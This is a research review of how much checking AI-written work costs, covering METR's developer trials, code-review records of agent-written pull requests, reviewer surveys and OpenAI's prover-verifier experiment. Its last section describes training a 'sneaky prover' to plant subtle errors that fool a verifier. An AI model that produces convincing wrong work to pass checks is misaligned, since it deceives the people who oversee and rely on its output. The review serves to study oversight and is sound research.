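*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a METR trial that timed 16 developers doing real work on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The developers listed 246 bugs to fix and features to add, each taking about two hours, and a simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed for each one. Because the developers had already defined the tasks, they could not choose them to suit the AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

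The recorded times included the developer's work up to submitting the change and any fixes made after another developer reviewed it. They did not include the reviewer's time, so even this trial missed part of the verification cost. The developers reported their times themselves, but the lengths of their screen recordings gave almost the same result.

A typical task took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Lijo reanalyzed the public data and found that total hours rose by 24%, because times with AI varied more and the longest tasks have the most effect on a total. With only 16 developers, the evidence for any slowdown is borderline, and Lijo's interval from a more cautious method just includes zero.

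The average also doesn't show which tasks AI helped with. Each task was done once, with or without AI, so nobody knows how long it would have taken the other way. Lijo calculated that the data are compatible with AI having sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI and may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their code extremely well, the projects were large (over a million lines on average), the AI was unreliable, and it lacked the unwritten knowledge that experienced contributors rely on. All of these factors could be weaker in new or unfamiliar projects, and the researchers warn against applying the result to such projects.

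### How much of the time was checking

The total time doesn't separate checking from other work, but the trial's screen recordings give some idea of how long checking took. The researchers labelled what developers were doing at intervals of about ten seconds. In the 44 usable recordings of tasks with AI allowed, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line of AI code, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it.

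Suppose a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it. At those rates, the developer spends about 11 minutes reviewing and cleaning up and 5 waiting. Without either, the task would still take 103 minutes, so these two activities account for most of the slowdown but perhaps not all of it. This estimate is rough because it applies shares from 44 recordings to the average for all the tasks. The 9% probably also understates the time spent checking, because the researchers labelled testing and debugging separately, and developers test AI code partly to find out whether it works.

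The closest measure of escaped errors is the time developers spent fixing their changes after review. Lijo found this time recorded for 230 tasks, with an average of 14.9 minutes with AI and 9.7 without. The difference of 5.2 minutes has an interval from −0.6 to 12.1, so it could be due to chance. Fixing time is also an imperfect measure because reviewers ask for style changes as well as corrections and miss some errors, and nobody audited the code after it entered the projects.

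### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%. After finishing, they estimated that it had saved them 20%. AI increased their measured time by 19%, so both figures were off by about 40 percentage points. Experts in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38%.

One possible reason is that people notice effort more than time. Some developers said working with AI felt easier, though others noticed no difference, and 69% kept using Cursor after the trial. The developers were not slowed down on the tasks where they expected the largest gains from AI, so they could rank the tasks even though they misjudged the overall effect.

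This matters for every estimate of verification cost that relies on asking people. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working 3 times faster with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed and value can differ because AI leads people to do tasks that would otherwise not have been worth the time, such as building an interactive dashboard their project hardly needs.

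METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, and METR suspects they adjusted their answers after reading about the earlier trial. METR examined seven people who gave at least two value estimates of ten times or more. It could inspect public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated the gain. The survey has its own selection problem, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

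### The follow-up and why it failed

In August 2025 METR began a larger trial with newer tools, in which 57 developers completed more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). The ten who had taken part in the first trial were 18% faster with AI, with an interval from 38% faster to 9% slower. The 47 new recruits were 4% faster, with an interval from 15% faster to 9% slower. Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

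METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because developers had become unwilling to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks for which AI saved the most time, and METR thinks the true speedup was larger than it measured. METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

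Some of this selection already occurred in the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant describes holding back tasks that seemed too important or daunting to risk doing without AI, and large, open-ended tasks that were hard to define in advance. The participant also warns that the slowdown finding would soon be out of date.

The newer tools also made time harder to record. Developers often started an agent on one task and worked on something else until it finished. The wait then takes little of their time, but developers who switch between several agents may find it hard to say how long they spent checking each one's work.

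METR is considering several new designs, and each has a drawback. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop people from holding tasks back, but they would no longer be doing their own work. Assigning each developer to AI or no AI for the whole trial would also help with this problem, but it would deter even more of the people who rely on AI and make effects harder to detect. Lijo calculated that the first trial could reliably detect only effects of about 25% or more, and that detecting a 10% effect would take about 1,350 tasks. At two hours each and $150 an hour, that is about $400,000 in pay, so developers of AI models are unlikely to repeat such a trial for every release.

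### Estimates from 2026 without a control group

METR has since tried methods that don't require anyone to give up AI. METR (2026) collected 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff produced in January 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. An AI judge estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work in each transcript, and METR divided this by the time the staff had spent. The ratio ranged from about 1.5 for some staff to about 13 for one, who usually ran more than two agents at once.

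METR treats these ratios as a soft upper limit on the real gain because staff used Claude Code only where they expected it to help, and partly on work they would otherwise have skipped. The judge's estimates were also higher than people's in most of the cases METR checked.

The method is particularly weak on verification. It counts a person as working during any ten-minute period in which they typed a message to the AI, so half an hour spent reading a long change without sending a message may add nothing to the total. The judge is also instructed to treat a task as successful if the user moves on without complaint. A task with an unnoticed error would therefore count as time saved.

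A later estimate is based on the amount of code merged. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. METR (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, all of which implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that code is as good, line for line, as it was before 2025 and no wordier. Reviewers would have to examine the code to test that assumption, because timing the work would not reveal changes in the code's quality or wordiness.

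These estimates and the follow-up trial both suggest that the 2025 slowdown no longer holds for software work. They provide much less evidence of how much checking has decreased.

### Faster and more often wrong

Errors are easier to count when a task has a known answer. Lijo reports the results of a trial in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting work but was chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly.

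| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 37.7 min |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 min |
| GPT-4 and an overview of how to prompt it | 60.0% | 26.2 min |

Consultants with AI and training took 30% less time but were wrong 40% of the time, compared with 15.5% for those without AI. A study that only timed them would have missed the extra errors. Using the break-even calculation, Lijo found that AI saved time overall on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 48 minutes, which is longer than the whole task took without AI. Consultants who received the prompting overview finished 4.7 minutes sooner than those who had only GPT-4, but they made more errors.

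On tasks that suited GPT-4, consultants with AI were 25% faster and their work scored at least 30% higher. The other trials Lijo collected vary just as much in their combination of time and quality.

| Work | Time with AI | Quality with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Programming a small web server | 56% less | 7 points more successes, may be chance |
| Writing tasks | 40% less | Grades 18% higher |
| Doctors reasoning through cases | 119 seconds more per case | Reasoning scores 6.5% higher |
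| Developers working on their own projects | 19% more | 5 more minutes of fixes after review, may be chance |

The web server and the developers' own projects both involved programming, but the results differed widely. Becker and colleagues point out that the web server was a very basic program and the programmers could see the automatic tests it had to pass. Those tests did most of the checking for them, whereas the developers in METR's trial had to satisfy themselves and a demanding reviewer. The tasks also differed in size and familiarity, so verification cost is only one possible explanation.

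Timing the whole job can show that the consultants finished sooner, and the answer key shows how many more errors they made, but neither shows how they spent their time. They may have trusted GPT-4 too much and skipped checks they would have made if they had known how often it was wrong. Or they may have judged, correctly, that a wrong answer in an experiment would do them little harm, and so checked less. Lijo notes that the published data fit both explanations. An experiment could distinguish between them by telling some consultants how often the model fails on the task, or by raising the penalty for a wrong answer.

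## Review records and surveys on AI-written code

Trials that time whole jobs are expensive and go out of date quickly, as METR's did. Software projects keep public records of code review, and since 2025 these have included many changes written by AI agents. Some researchers have looked in these records for signs of how much checking such changes get, and others have surveyed the reviewers. The records cover far more work than any trial, but they do not include the time a reviewer spends.

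### What a pull request records

Most open-source projects keep their code in a repository, a shared store with a full history of changes, on a site such as GitHub. To change the code, a developer or an AI agent opens a pull request, which contains the changed lines, a title and a description. Automatic tests usually run on it. Other people and AI review tools can comment on the whole change or on particular lines, ask for revisions and approve it. Someone with permission then merges the change into the project or closes the request. The site logs the time of each event.

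Researchers get three main measures from these logs: the time from opening a pull request to merging it, the number of comments, and the number of rounds of back-and-forth between reviewer and author. None of these measures how much time reviewers spend. Time to merge includes nights, weekends and hours in a queue, and it leaves out any reading the developer did before opening the pull request. A reviewer who skims and points out five spelling mistakes can leave more comments than one who reads 400 lines closely and finds nothing wrong. An extra round may mean that the reviewer caught a bug or that the author misunderstood a reviewer's request.

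Four invented changes show the problem.

| What happened | Time to merge | Comments | Time spent checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reviewer read and approved a one-line fix to the documentation | 10 min | 0 | 1 min |
| A developer read a large change closely in the agent's own window, then opened the request | 10 min | 0 | 60 min |
| Nobody read a large change | 10 min | 0 | 0 min |
| A large change waited two days, and a reviewer then skimmed it | 48 h | 1 | 5 min |

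The first three leave the same record, and the fourth looks like the most careful review although it took five minutes.

### Review without people

Many of the studies use AIDev, a public dataset from 2025 of more than 932,000 pull requests, which identifies those written by coding agents such as OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Devin. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the dataset's more popular projects. Of these, 20,621 had no recorded review. Among the other 12,975, AI agents alone reviewed 7,625, people alone reviewed 1,316, and both reviewed 4,034. A person's review was therefore recorded on 16% of all the agent-written pull requests studied.

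Duma and colleagues then compared agent-written and human-written changes within the projects that had both.

| | Agent-written, all projects | Agent-written, shared projects | Human-written, shared projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 33,596 | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| No recorded review | 61% | 29% | 35% |
| Reviews from agents only | 23% | 41% | 35% |
| Review from at least one person | 16% | 30% | 31% |

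In the shared projects, people visibly took part in reviewing agent-written and human-written changes about equally often. Most of the agent-written changes without a review came from the other projects, where 74% of agent-written changes had none. Some of those may be small projects whose owner runs the agent and merges its work directly, but the counts can't confirm this.

In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agent-written changes were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failing test, compared with 2% on human-written changes. Such an instruction can follow careful reading, so it isn't evidence of less checking. The researchers' category for ordinary human review is broad enough to include "thanks" and "lgtm" (looks good to me). They counted a silent approval as no review and did not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

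Reviews by agents lead to fewer changes than reviews by people. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied comments on specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI reviewer started ended after its first comment. Developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI reviewers suggested, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested. In 872 of the 928 conversations where an agent reviewed agent-written code, the same agent had written the code. Catalini and colleagues' worry about AI checkers that share the author's blind spots applies most directly to these cases.

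### More changes reviewed, perhaps less closely

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller et al., 2026) is the largest record of how code review has changed over time. It covers pull requests up to February 2026 from 2,860 GitHub projects that had received both agent-written and human-written changes. Among projects with agent-written changes, the share that merged all of them without human review fell from 34% in May 2025 to 13% in February 2026. Over the same period, the share of all merged agent-written changes that no person had reviewed fell from over half to about 12%, while the share for human-written changes stayed at about 14%.

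These figures include reviews by the person who ran the agent, so Agarwal and colleagues also looked at who took part. The table averages each project's shares over the whole period, so its figures for changes without human review are higher than the latest ones.

| People who took part in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who ran the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
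| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

Whether review has become more independent depends on who counts as the author. If the agent is the author, the person who ran it counts as an independent reviewer, and 65.5% of agent-written changes got an independent human review, compared with 48.0% of human-written ones. If the agent is a tool, that person is reviewing their own work, and the figure for agent-written changes drops to 25.4%. Both views are partly right. The person who ran the agent didn't write the code, so they can judge it with some detachment, but if they misunderstood the problem when they wrote the request, they will probably misjudge the result in the same way.

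*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers became more lenient toward agent-written pull requests as they gained experience. Across 11,429 reviews by 400 people, the approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, comments on specific lines fell by 22%, and the delay before a review grew to 3.5 times its earlier length. The typical change did not get smaller, and the approval rate for human-written changes in the same projects fell. The study concludes that reviewers had grown used to approving agents' work and spent less time inspecting it, despite the longer delay.

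The two results measure different things, although Agarwal and colleagues describe them as opposites. More changes can get a review while each reviewer looks less closely. Reviewers may also have learned which changes are safe, or how to instruct an agent so that less goes wrong. In that case they would be right to check less, as reviewers should in Lijo's model when errors become rarer. Choosing between these explanations would require a count of the errors reviewers missed, which neither study has.

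### What a fast merge can mean

In Agarwal and colleagues' data, projects merged agent-written changes faster than human-written ones. Between May 2025 and early 2026, the median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes to two or three hours for agent-written changes, and from about five hours to eight for human-written ones. Of the agent-written changes, 50.2% got no review comments, compared with 37.9% of the human-written ones.

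One reason may be that the changes are small. In *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026) found that projects merged 28.3% of 33,707 agent-written pull requests in less than a minute. These had a median of 68 changed lines, against 104 for the rest, and touched important configuration files less often (7.1% against 18.4%). But 68 lines are too many to read carefully in a minute, so either someone read the change before opening the request or nobody read it carefully before merging.

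Users merged 42.9% of Codex's 21,799 pull requests within a minute, and no more than 3% of those from Claude, Devin or Copilot. By these figures, Codex accounts for about 98% of the instant merges. The pattern therefore reflects how people used Codex in 2025 more than it reflects AI-written code in general. If many of them read the code in Codex before opening the pull request, the time to merge would leave out that checking.

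Another possible reason is that some changes are, or seem, easy to check. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that sometimes merge without review, 69% of agent-written changes to tests skipped review, compared with 41% for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does) and 25% for bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rate was between 8% and 14% for every type. The researchers suggest that projects decide which agent-written changes to review by how risky they seem. If so, skipping review of tests is questionable, because a wrong test breaks nothing when it is merged, but people later rely on it to decide whether other code works.

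Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, describe three pull requests that Codex wrote for the same project, Kiln. The first made a narrow change to the test configuration. It passed all 14 automatic checks, and the project merged it within about a day with no recorded discussion. A broader change took about two weeks and several revisions. A third stayed open for about five weeks before a developer closed it unfinished, commenting that Codex "did a decent job, but I had to fix a lot". Because the agent and project were the same each time, the breadth of the task probably explains much of the difference. However, it is unclear whether someone read the first change before merging it or relied on the 14 checks.

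### Longer conversations

If AI-written code is harder to review, reviewers might need more exchanges to settle a point. Zhong and colleagues report that human reviewers go through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code than on human-written code. The study covers 278,790 review conversations, but only 6,519 are about agent-written code that a person reviewed, against 116,874 about human-written code. The researchers counted each comment as a round, and conversations about human-written code averaged 1.76 comments, so the increase is about one extra comment in every five conversations.

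Some of the extra comments come from the agents. In about two-thirds of the conversations about agent-written code, the agent replied after the reviewer's first turn. In one, a reviewer asked an agent to move part of its work into a separate pull request. The agent offered to do so, then said it could not create pull requests, and the conversation ran to 16 turns. The reviewer spends time on an exchange like this without checking any code.

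Reviewers also asked fewer questions about agent-written code. Requests for clarification, such as why the author had removed something, made up 31% of their opening comments on human-written code and 17% on agent-written code. Either the agent's work was clearer or reviewers saw less point in asking an agent for its reasons. Reviewers' survey responses support the second explanation.

### Predicting review effort from a change's size

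If reviewers knew in advance which changes would take the most work, they could plan their time or send those changes back. Dao and colleagues trained a model to identify these high-effort pull requests when an agent opens them. They defined high effort as being in the top fifth by number of reviews and comments. The model uses features such as the number of lines and files changed, the file types and the length of the description.

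The model's score is its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen high-effort change above a randomly chosen change that is not high-effort. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| What the model used | Tested on later pull requests | Tested on unfamiliar projects |
|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| Size alone | 0.93 | 0.65 |

On later pull requests, size alone predicts review effort almost as well as the full model. It is a much weaker predictor on unfamiliar projects, probably because what counts as a large change differs between projects. A language model that read only the description scored 0.52 on unfamiliar projects, barely better than guessing. If maintainers reviewed only the fifth of changes with the highest predicted effort, they would cover 69% of the high-effort ones. Dao and colleagues recommend flagging any change that adds more than 500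 lines and quickly rejecting complex changes submitted without a plan. They admit this could penalise large changes that a project needs.

The model predicts how much discussion a change attracts, which may differ from how much checking it needs. For example, a 2,000-line change that someone merged without reading counts as low effort. Bots wrote some of the comments, but excluding those comments changed only 1% of the labels. Nobody has tested the prediction against minutes of reviewer time. Even a small sample of timed reviews would show whether size and file type predict checking time as well as they predict discussion.

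Some review effort is wasted because the agent never responds. Dao and colleagues found that 3.8% of 2,364 pull requests that received human feedback were rejected after the agent had made no further changes for more than two weeks.

### Merge rates and later bugs

A merge rate depends on the reviewers as well as the quality of the code. METR's maintainers, who look after the widely used Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, would have rejected about half of the agent-written fixes that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* reports that the rejection rate ranged from half to two-thirds depending on the model. If half were rejected, a model that scores 60% on the benchmark would produce a mergeable fix for about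 30% of its tasks.

Merge rates in the field are higher. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied 9,428 agent-written pull requests in 489 Python projects, with data up to November 2025. After adjusting for the project and the stage of its work with agents, they estimated that a project would merge 84% of Claude's pull requests, 74% of Codex's and 43% of Devin's. The unadjusted rate for human-written pull requests was about 85%.

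The two sets of figures are compatible. In METR's study, any fix that passed the tests could go to a maintainer, and the agent had no chance to revise it. In the field, people choose which tasks to give an agent, throw away bad attempts before anyone else sees them, and ask for revisions. The field rate therefore reflects the agent's work after some human checking and repair. It also includes changes that nobody read.

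Bugs found later are the closest match in the records to escaped errors. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues compared 2,275 merged agent-written changes with 2,275 merged human-written ones and checked which were later found to have introduced a bug. The agents' changes introduced bugs about as often as the human-written ones or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

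*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company under a "2x mandate" and looked for signs that lenient review had let bad code through. Developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix within a week of merging an AI-written change than after other changes, for which the rate was about 45%. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which is not a sign of bad code. The increase in bug fixes was no more than would be expected from developers being busier after merging AI-written changes.

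These results are mildly reassuring, but they include only bugs that somebody found and fixed. In the company study, a fix may also have repaired something else in the same project rather than the AI-written change. Agents may also get easier tasks, which would make an equal rate of bugs less impressive.

### Experiments on reviewers

An experiment can separate the effect of AI authorship from differences in the task. Most experiments on code reviewers have changed only the label on the code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 software engineers reviewed code, some of it labelled as written by a language model, while a device tracked their eyes. They gave the labelled code the same scrutiny but spent more time on it.

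In the experiment reported in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code. One contained four planted bugs, two contained two each, and one contained none. For each participant, the researchers randomly assigned labels that described the code's author as junior or very senior, and as having used AI or not. Only the seniority label biased the ratings.

*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reviews earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In an experiment with 28 students, Tang and colleagues told some of them that a language model had written the code, and those students put more effort into some kinds of checking. In the largest experiment, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed revision. Labelling the code's origin had no clear effect, but developers accepted more wrong revisions when the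 code was more complex. If that holds generally, reviewers' errors depend more on the complexity of AI-written code than on whether they know its origin.

All of these experiments test what reviewers do when they believe that code is AI-written, not whether real AI-written code takes longer to check or has errors that are harder to find. To test that, researchers would have to randomly assign real agent-written and human-written changes to reviewers, time the reviews, and count the bugs they missed. No such study appears to exist. METR's study came closest, because its maintainers judged both kinds of change without knowing which was which.

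### What reviewers say about checking AI-written code

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. The respondents answered the same questions about human-written and AI-written changes.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| High or very high trust before reading | 52.7% | 15.5% |
| Approve mainly because tests cover the risky behaviour | 41.0% | 23.8% |
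| Approve mainly because they have reasoned through the critical cases | 28.5% | 55.2% |
| Approve despite an unresolved doubt, and note it | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| Block approval until the doubt is resolved | 19.4% | 43.9% |
| Rewrite part of the logic as a check | 11.1% | 20.5% |

The second and third rows matter most for verification cost. Running a test takes almost no human time, but reasoning through the critical cases takes human attention. Respondents relied less on tests partly because the agent often writes the tests too, and some complained that generated tests were shallow. Of the respondents, 61.1% said they need more evidence before approving an AI-written change.

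However, the reviewers didn't report using more methods to check AI-written changes. For complicated logic, they reported using about three methods for both AI-written and human-written changes. When they ranked eight review activities by time, they placed running the code higher for AI-written changes and understanding the author's intent from the description lower. The rankings don't measure minutes, so they show how reviewers say they divide their time but not whether they spend more time on AI-written changes.

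Of the 158 respondents who explained why AI-written changes are harder to approve, 40.5% mentioned missing knowledge of the project, 29.7% mentioned unclear intent, and 29.1% mentioned code that looks right but isn't. One respondent wrote that there is "no author intent to appeal to", which fits the drop in clarifying questions that Zhong and colleagues found.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same survey, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. It reports that 77.8% of respondents had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common. The paper uses the term "reviewability debt" for the work an author leaves to the reviewer when a change looks finished but its purpose, scope, testing or future owner is unclear. One respondent described authors as "treating the reviewer as a human debugger". Another worried about changes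 that save the author ten minutes and take the reviewer an hour. Ma makes the same complaint about scientific papers.

Two-thirds of reviewers (66.5%) said they want the automatic tests to pass before they look at an AI-written change, and 64.9% said they are likely to postpone or skip one with a vague, generic description. About half said the same of very large changes that the author had not broken into parts. Reviewers who hold off in these cases return the work of preparing the change to the person who ran the agent.

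To look for explanations, Agarwal and colleagues collected 38,709 public blog posts, articles and Reddit threads in which developers discuss code review. Language models labeled a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026, and the researchers used the labels to map 67 claimed causal links. Many writers say that reviewers read less closely as their workload grows, and that polished code makes them less careful. The claim about polished code resembles Park and colleagues' finding that a confident tone in written reasoning led people to report fewer errors. Writers also say that wary reviewers read more closely and catch more problems. They disagree about whether AI reviewers improve code quality.

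The map lists hypotheses that Agarwal and colleagues have not tested. Some of the documents may be AI-written, and some come from companies that sell coding agents or review tools. One claims, for example, that the AI reviewer CodeRabbit catches about 82% of planted bugs, with 15% false positives. Figures from a vendor's own tests or usage logs need particular caution because the vendor chooses the bugs or the customers and has a product to sell. A high catch rate on planted bugs is also compatible with Zhong and colleagues' finding that developers adopt only a sixth of AI reviewers' suggestions.

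### Where the reports and the records disagree

Reviewers say they trust AI-written changes less, ask for more evidence and block approval more often. But review records show that projects merge these changes sooner and with less discussion, and that experienced reviewers approve more of them.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from studying different people. Rahman and colleagues recruited people who had reviewed other developers' code, mostly in open-source projects. In the records, a large share of the agent-written changes went through with no reviewer except the person who ran the agent, who may already have checked the code before opening the request. Strict review may therefore be typical of some kinds of project and quick merging typical of others.

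Reviewers may also misjudge their own strictness, as the developers in METR's trial misjudged their own speed. In two of the experiments above, the AI label had no clear effect on reviewers' ratings or decisions, even though most survey respondents say AI authorship lowers their trust. The survey's design could also exaggerate the contrast. When it asked whether respondents would accept a change that had passed its tests, the question about AI-written changes always came second and mentioned an additional human explanation, so Rahman and colleagues treat the differences in those answers as upper limits.

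Refactoring shows the clearest gap between what reviewers say and what they do. Reviewers said AI authorship mattered most for this kind of change. While 52.3% would accept, without further explanation, a human-written refactoring that passes its tests, only 19.7% would accept an AI-written one. Yet projects that sometimes skip review merged 41% of agent-written refactorings without it, a higher rate than for bug fixes. The survey is newer than the records and covers different projects, so practice may have since changed to match what reviewers say. Timing the same reviewers at work and counting the errors they miss would settle the question.

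## Experiments that train models to be easy to check

Developers can train a model to write work that is easier to check. Training requires scoring far more outputs than people could read, so researchers have mostly used a weaker AI model in place of the human checker. In the main experiment of this kind, the model's solutions stayed readable, but it got about a quarter fewer answers right than it could have otherwise. Two later experiments on smaller models avoided that loss, but neither tested whether people could check the results more easily.

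### Completeness and soundness

*Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes the main experiment, which was run at OpenAI on school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the prover, writes a worked solution, and a much smaller model, the verifier, scores how likely it is to be right. The verifier stands in for a human who is less capable than the model whose work they check.

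Kirchner and colleagues call the prover's work checkable if it meets two conditions:

- **Completeness:** the prover solves every problem correctly, and the verifier accepts every one of its solutions.
- **Soundness:** the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even one from a model that someone has trained to fool it.

In symbols, let correct(x, z) be 1 if solution z gives the right final answer to problem x, and 0 if it doesn't. Let v(x, z) be 1 if the verifier accepts the solution and 0 if it rejects it. If h is the helpful prover and s is any prover from the same family of models, then for every problem x:

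Completeness: correct(x, h(x)) = 1 and v(x, h(x)) = 1

Soundness: if correct(x, s(x)) = 0, then v(x, s(x)) = 0

The verifier violates soundness if it accepts a wrong answer, and completeness if it rejects a correct answer from the helpful prover. The definition needs both conditions because a verifier could be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything. Both conditions depend only on the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number through faulty steps counts as correct.

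The definitions come from the theory of interactive proofs, in which a powerful prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person may misjudge even a check laid out for them, so theorems about ideal verifiers don't automatically hold for human readers. Real models don't meet the conditions perfectly either, so Kirchner and colleagues measured how often the prover was right, how well the verifier told right solutions from wrong ones, and how much training another model needed to fool the verifier.

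### How the game works

The training method is a prover-verifier game, which Anil and colleagues proposed in 2021. In OpenAI's version, one large model plays two provers, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover earns reward for solutions that are right and that the verifier finds convincing. The sneaky prover earns reward for solutions that are wrong and convincing, and its prompt asks for a subtle flaw. Training proceeds in rounds:

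1. The researchers train the verifier on right and wrong solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to score the right ones higher.
2. They freeze the verifier and train the prover in both roles by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high reward more likely.
3. They add the new helpful and sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data and begin again.

Both models return to their starting state at the beginning of each round. Only the data changes, with a wider range of tricks each time. The prover and the verifier train on different problems.

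For each reward calculation, the prover writes a batch of solutions to one problem in a single role, either helpful or sneaky. V′ is the verifier's score for a solution minus the batch's average score. A solution fits the helpful role if it is right and the sneaky role if it is wrong.

- If V′ is above 0 and the solution fits the role, the reward is V′.
- If V′ is above 0 and the solution doesn't fit the role, the reward is −V′.
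- If V′ is 0 or less, the reward is −1.

For example, take a batch of four solutions.

| Verifier's score, relative to the average | Final answer | Reward if helpful | Reward if sneaky |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | Right | +2 | −2 |
| +1 | Wrong | −1 | +1 |
| −1 | Right | −1 | −1 |
| −2 | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

In the third row, a right answer earns a penalty if the verifier finds it unconvincing. Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized the prover's role, with a fixed penalty for any solution that didn't fit it. The two provers then seem to have quickly developed different styles. A verifier can tell such provers apart by style without learning to find errors, and fooling the verifier did not get consistently harder from round to round.

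With the main reward, the sneaky solutions became subtler. An early one about the length of three exams contains several blunders, such as 45 + 90 = 110. A later one works out how two flatmates should split the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, when a $50 gallon of paint covers 400 square feet. Its only error is giving 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The flatmates therefore buy four gallons instead of three, and each pays $100 instead of $75.

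The verifier also became harder to fool. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers against the verifier from each round, and these generally needed more training to succeed against later verifiers. The game worked when the verifier had between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions turned into nonsense. When the verifier was as large as the prover, it stopped improving and the solutions were hard to read. The researchers had not tuned every setting and could not rule out that better settings would have fixed both cases. The verifier size that best represents a human reader is also unclear, and probably differs from person to person.

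### What people could check in 45 seconds

For comparison, Kirchner and colleagues trained the same kind of model only to get the final answer right. It became very accurate, but it began to solve each problem several ways within one solution. Later its text became largely unintelligible, though its answers were still correct.

The researchers then collected almost 16,000 judgments of solutions from 75 contractors. Each contractor had 45 seconds per solution, with no calculator or scratch paper, and saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from each stage of training.

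The contractors could reliably tell which of the starting model's solutions were correct. They were slower and less accurate on solutions from the model trained only for correctness, and their accuracy fell most on problems that model could not reliably solve. On the helpful prover's solutions, their speed and accuracy improved from round to round. By the end, they could judge its solutions as well as the starting model's, although it solved many more of the problems. The starting model had learned its ordinary, readable style from human-written maths, and the game preserved that style without making solutions easier to check.

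Because contractors had 45 seconds per solution, the test partly measured the length of the solutions. A solution that works through a problem three times may be impossible to read in that time but easy to check in two minutes. The contractors' pay did not depend on accuracy, and nobody told them whether they had judged correctly. The instructions asked them to assess the whole solution. If the researchers scored their verdicts by the final answer, as they did in training, a contractor who rejected a right answer because of a faulty step would have been marked wrong.

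A more serious gap concerns soundness, because the wrong solutions in this test came from the helpful prover, the starting model and the model trained only for correctness, none of which had learned to write convincing wrong answers. Kirchner and colleagues showed people the sneaky prover's solutions only in an earlier pilot that they call potentially flawed. Ten contractors had a minute per solution and judged the rounds in order over about a month. Their accuracy on sneaky solutions fell from round to round, but fatigue could have caused that fall, and practice would have hidden part of it. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that a small verifier can keep honest solutions readable for people, but only weak evidence about how well people resist deliberate deception.

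### The legibility tax

The helpful prover was more accurate than the starting model but less accurate than the model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, give accuracies of about 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the model trained only for correctness.

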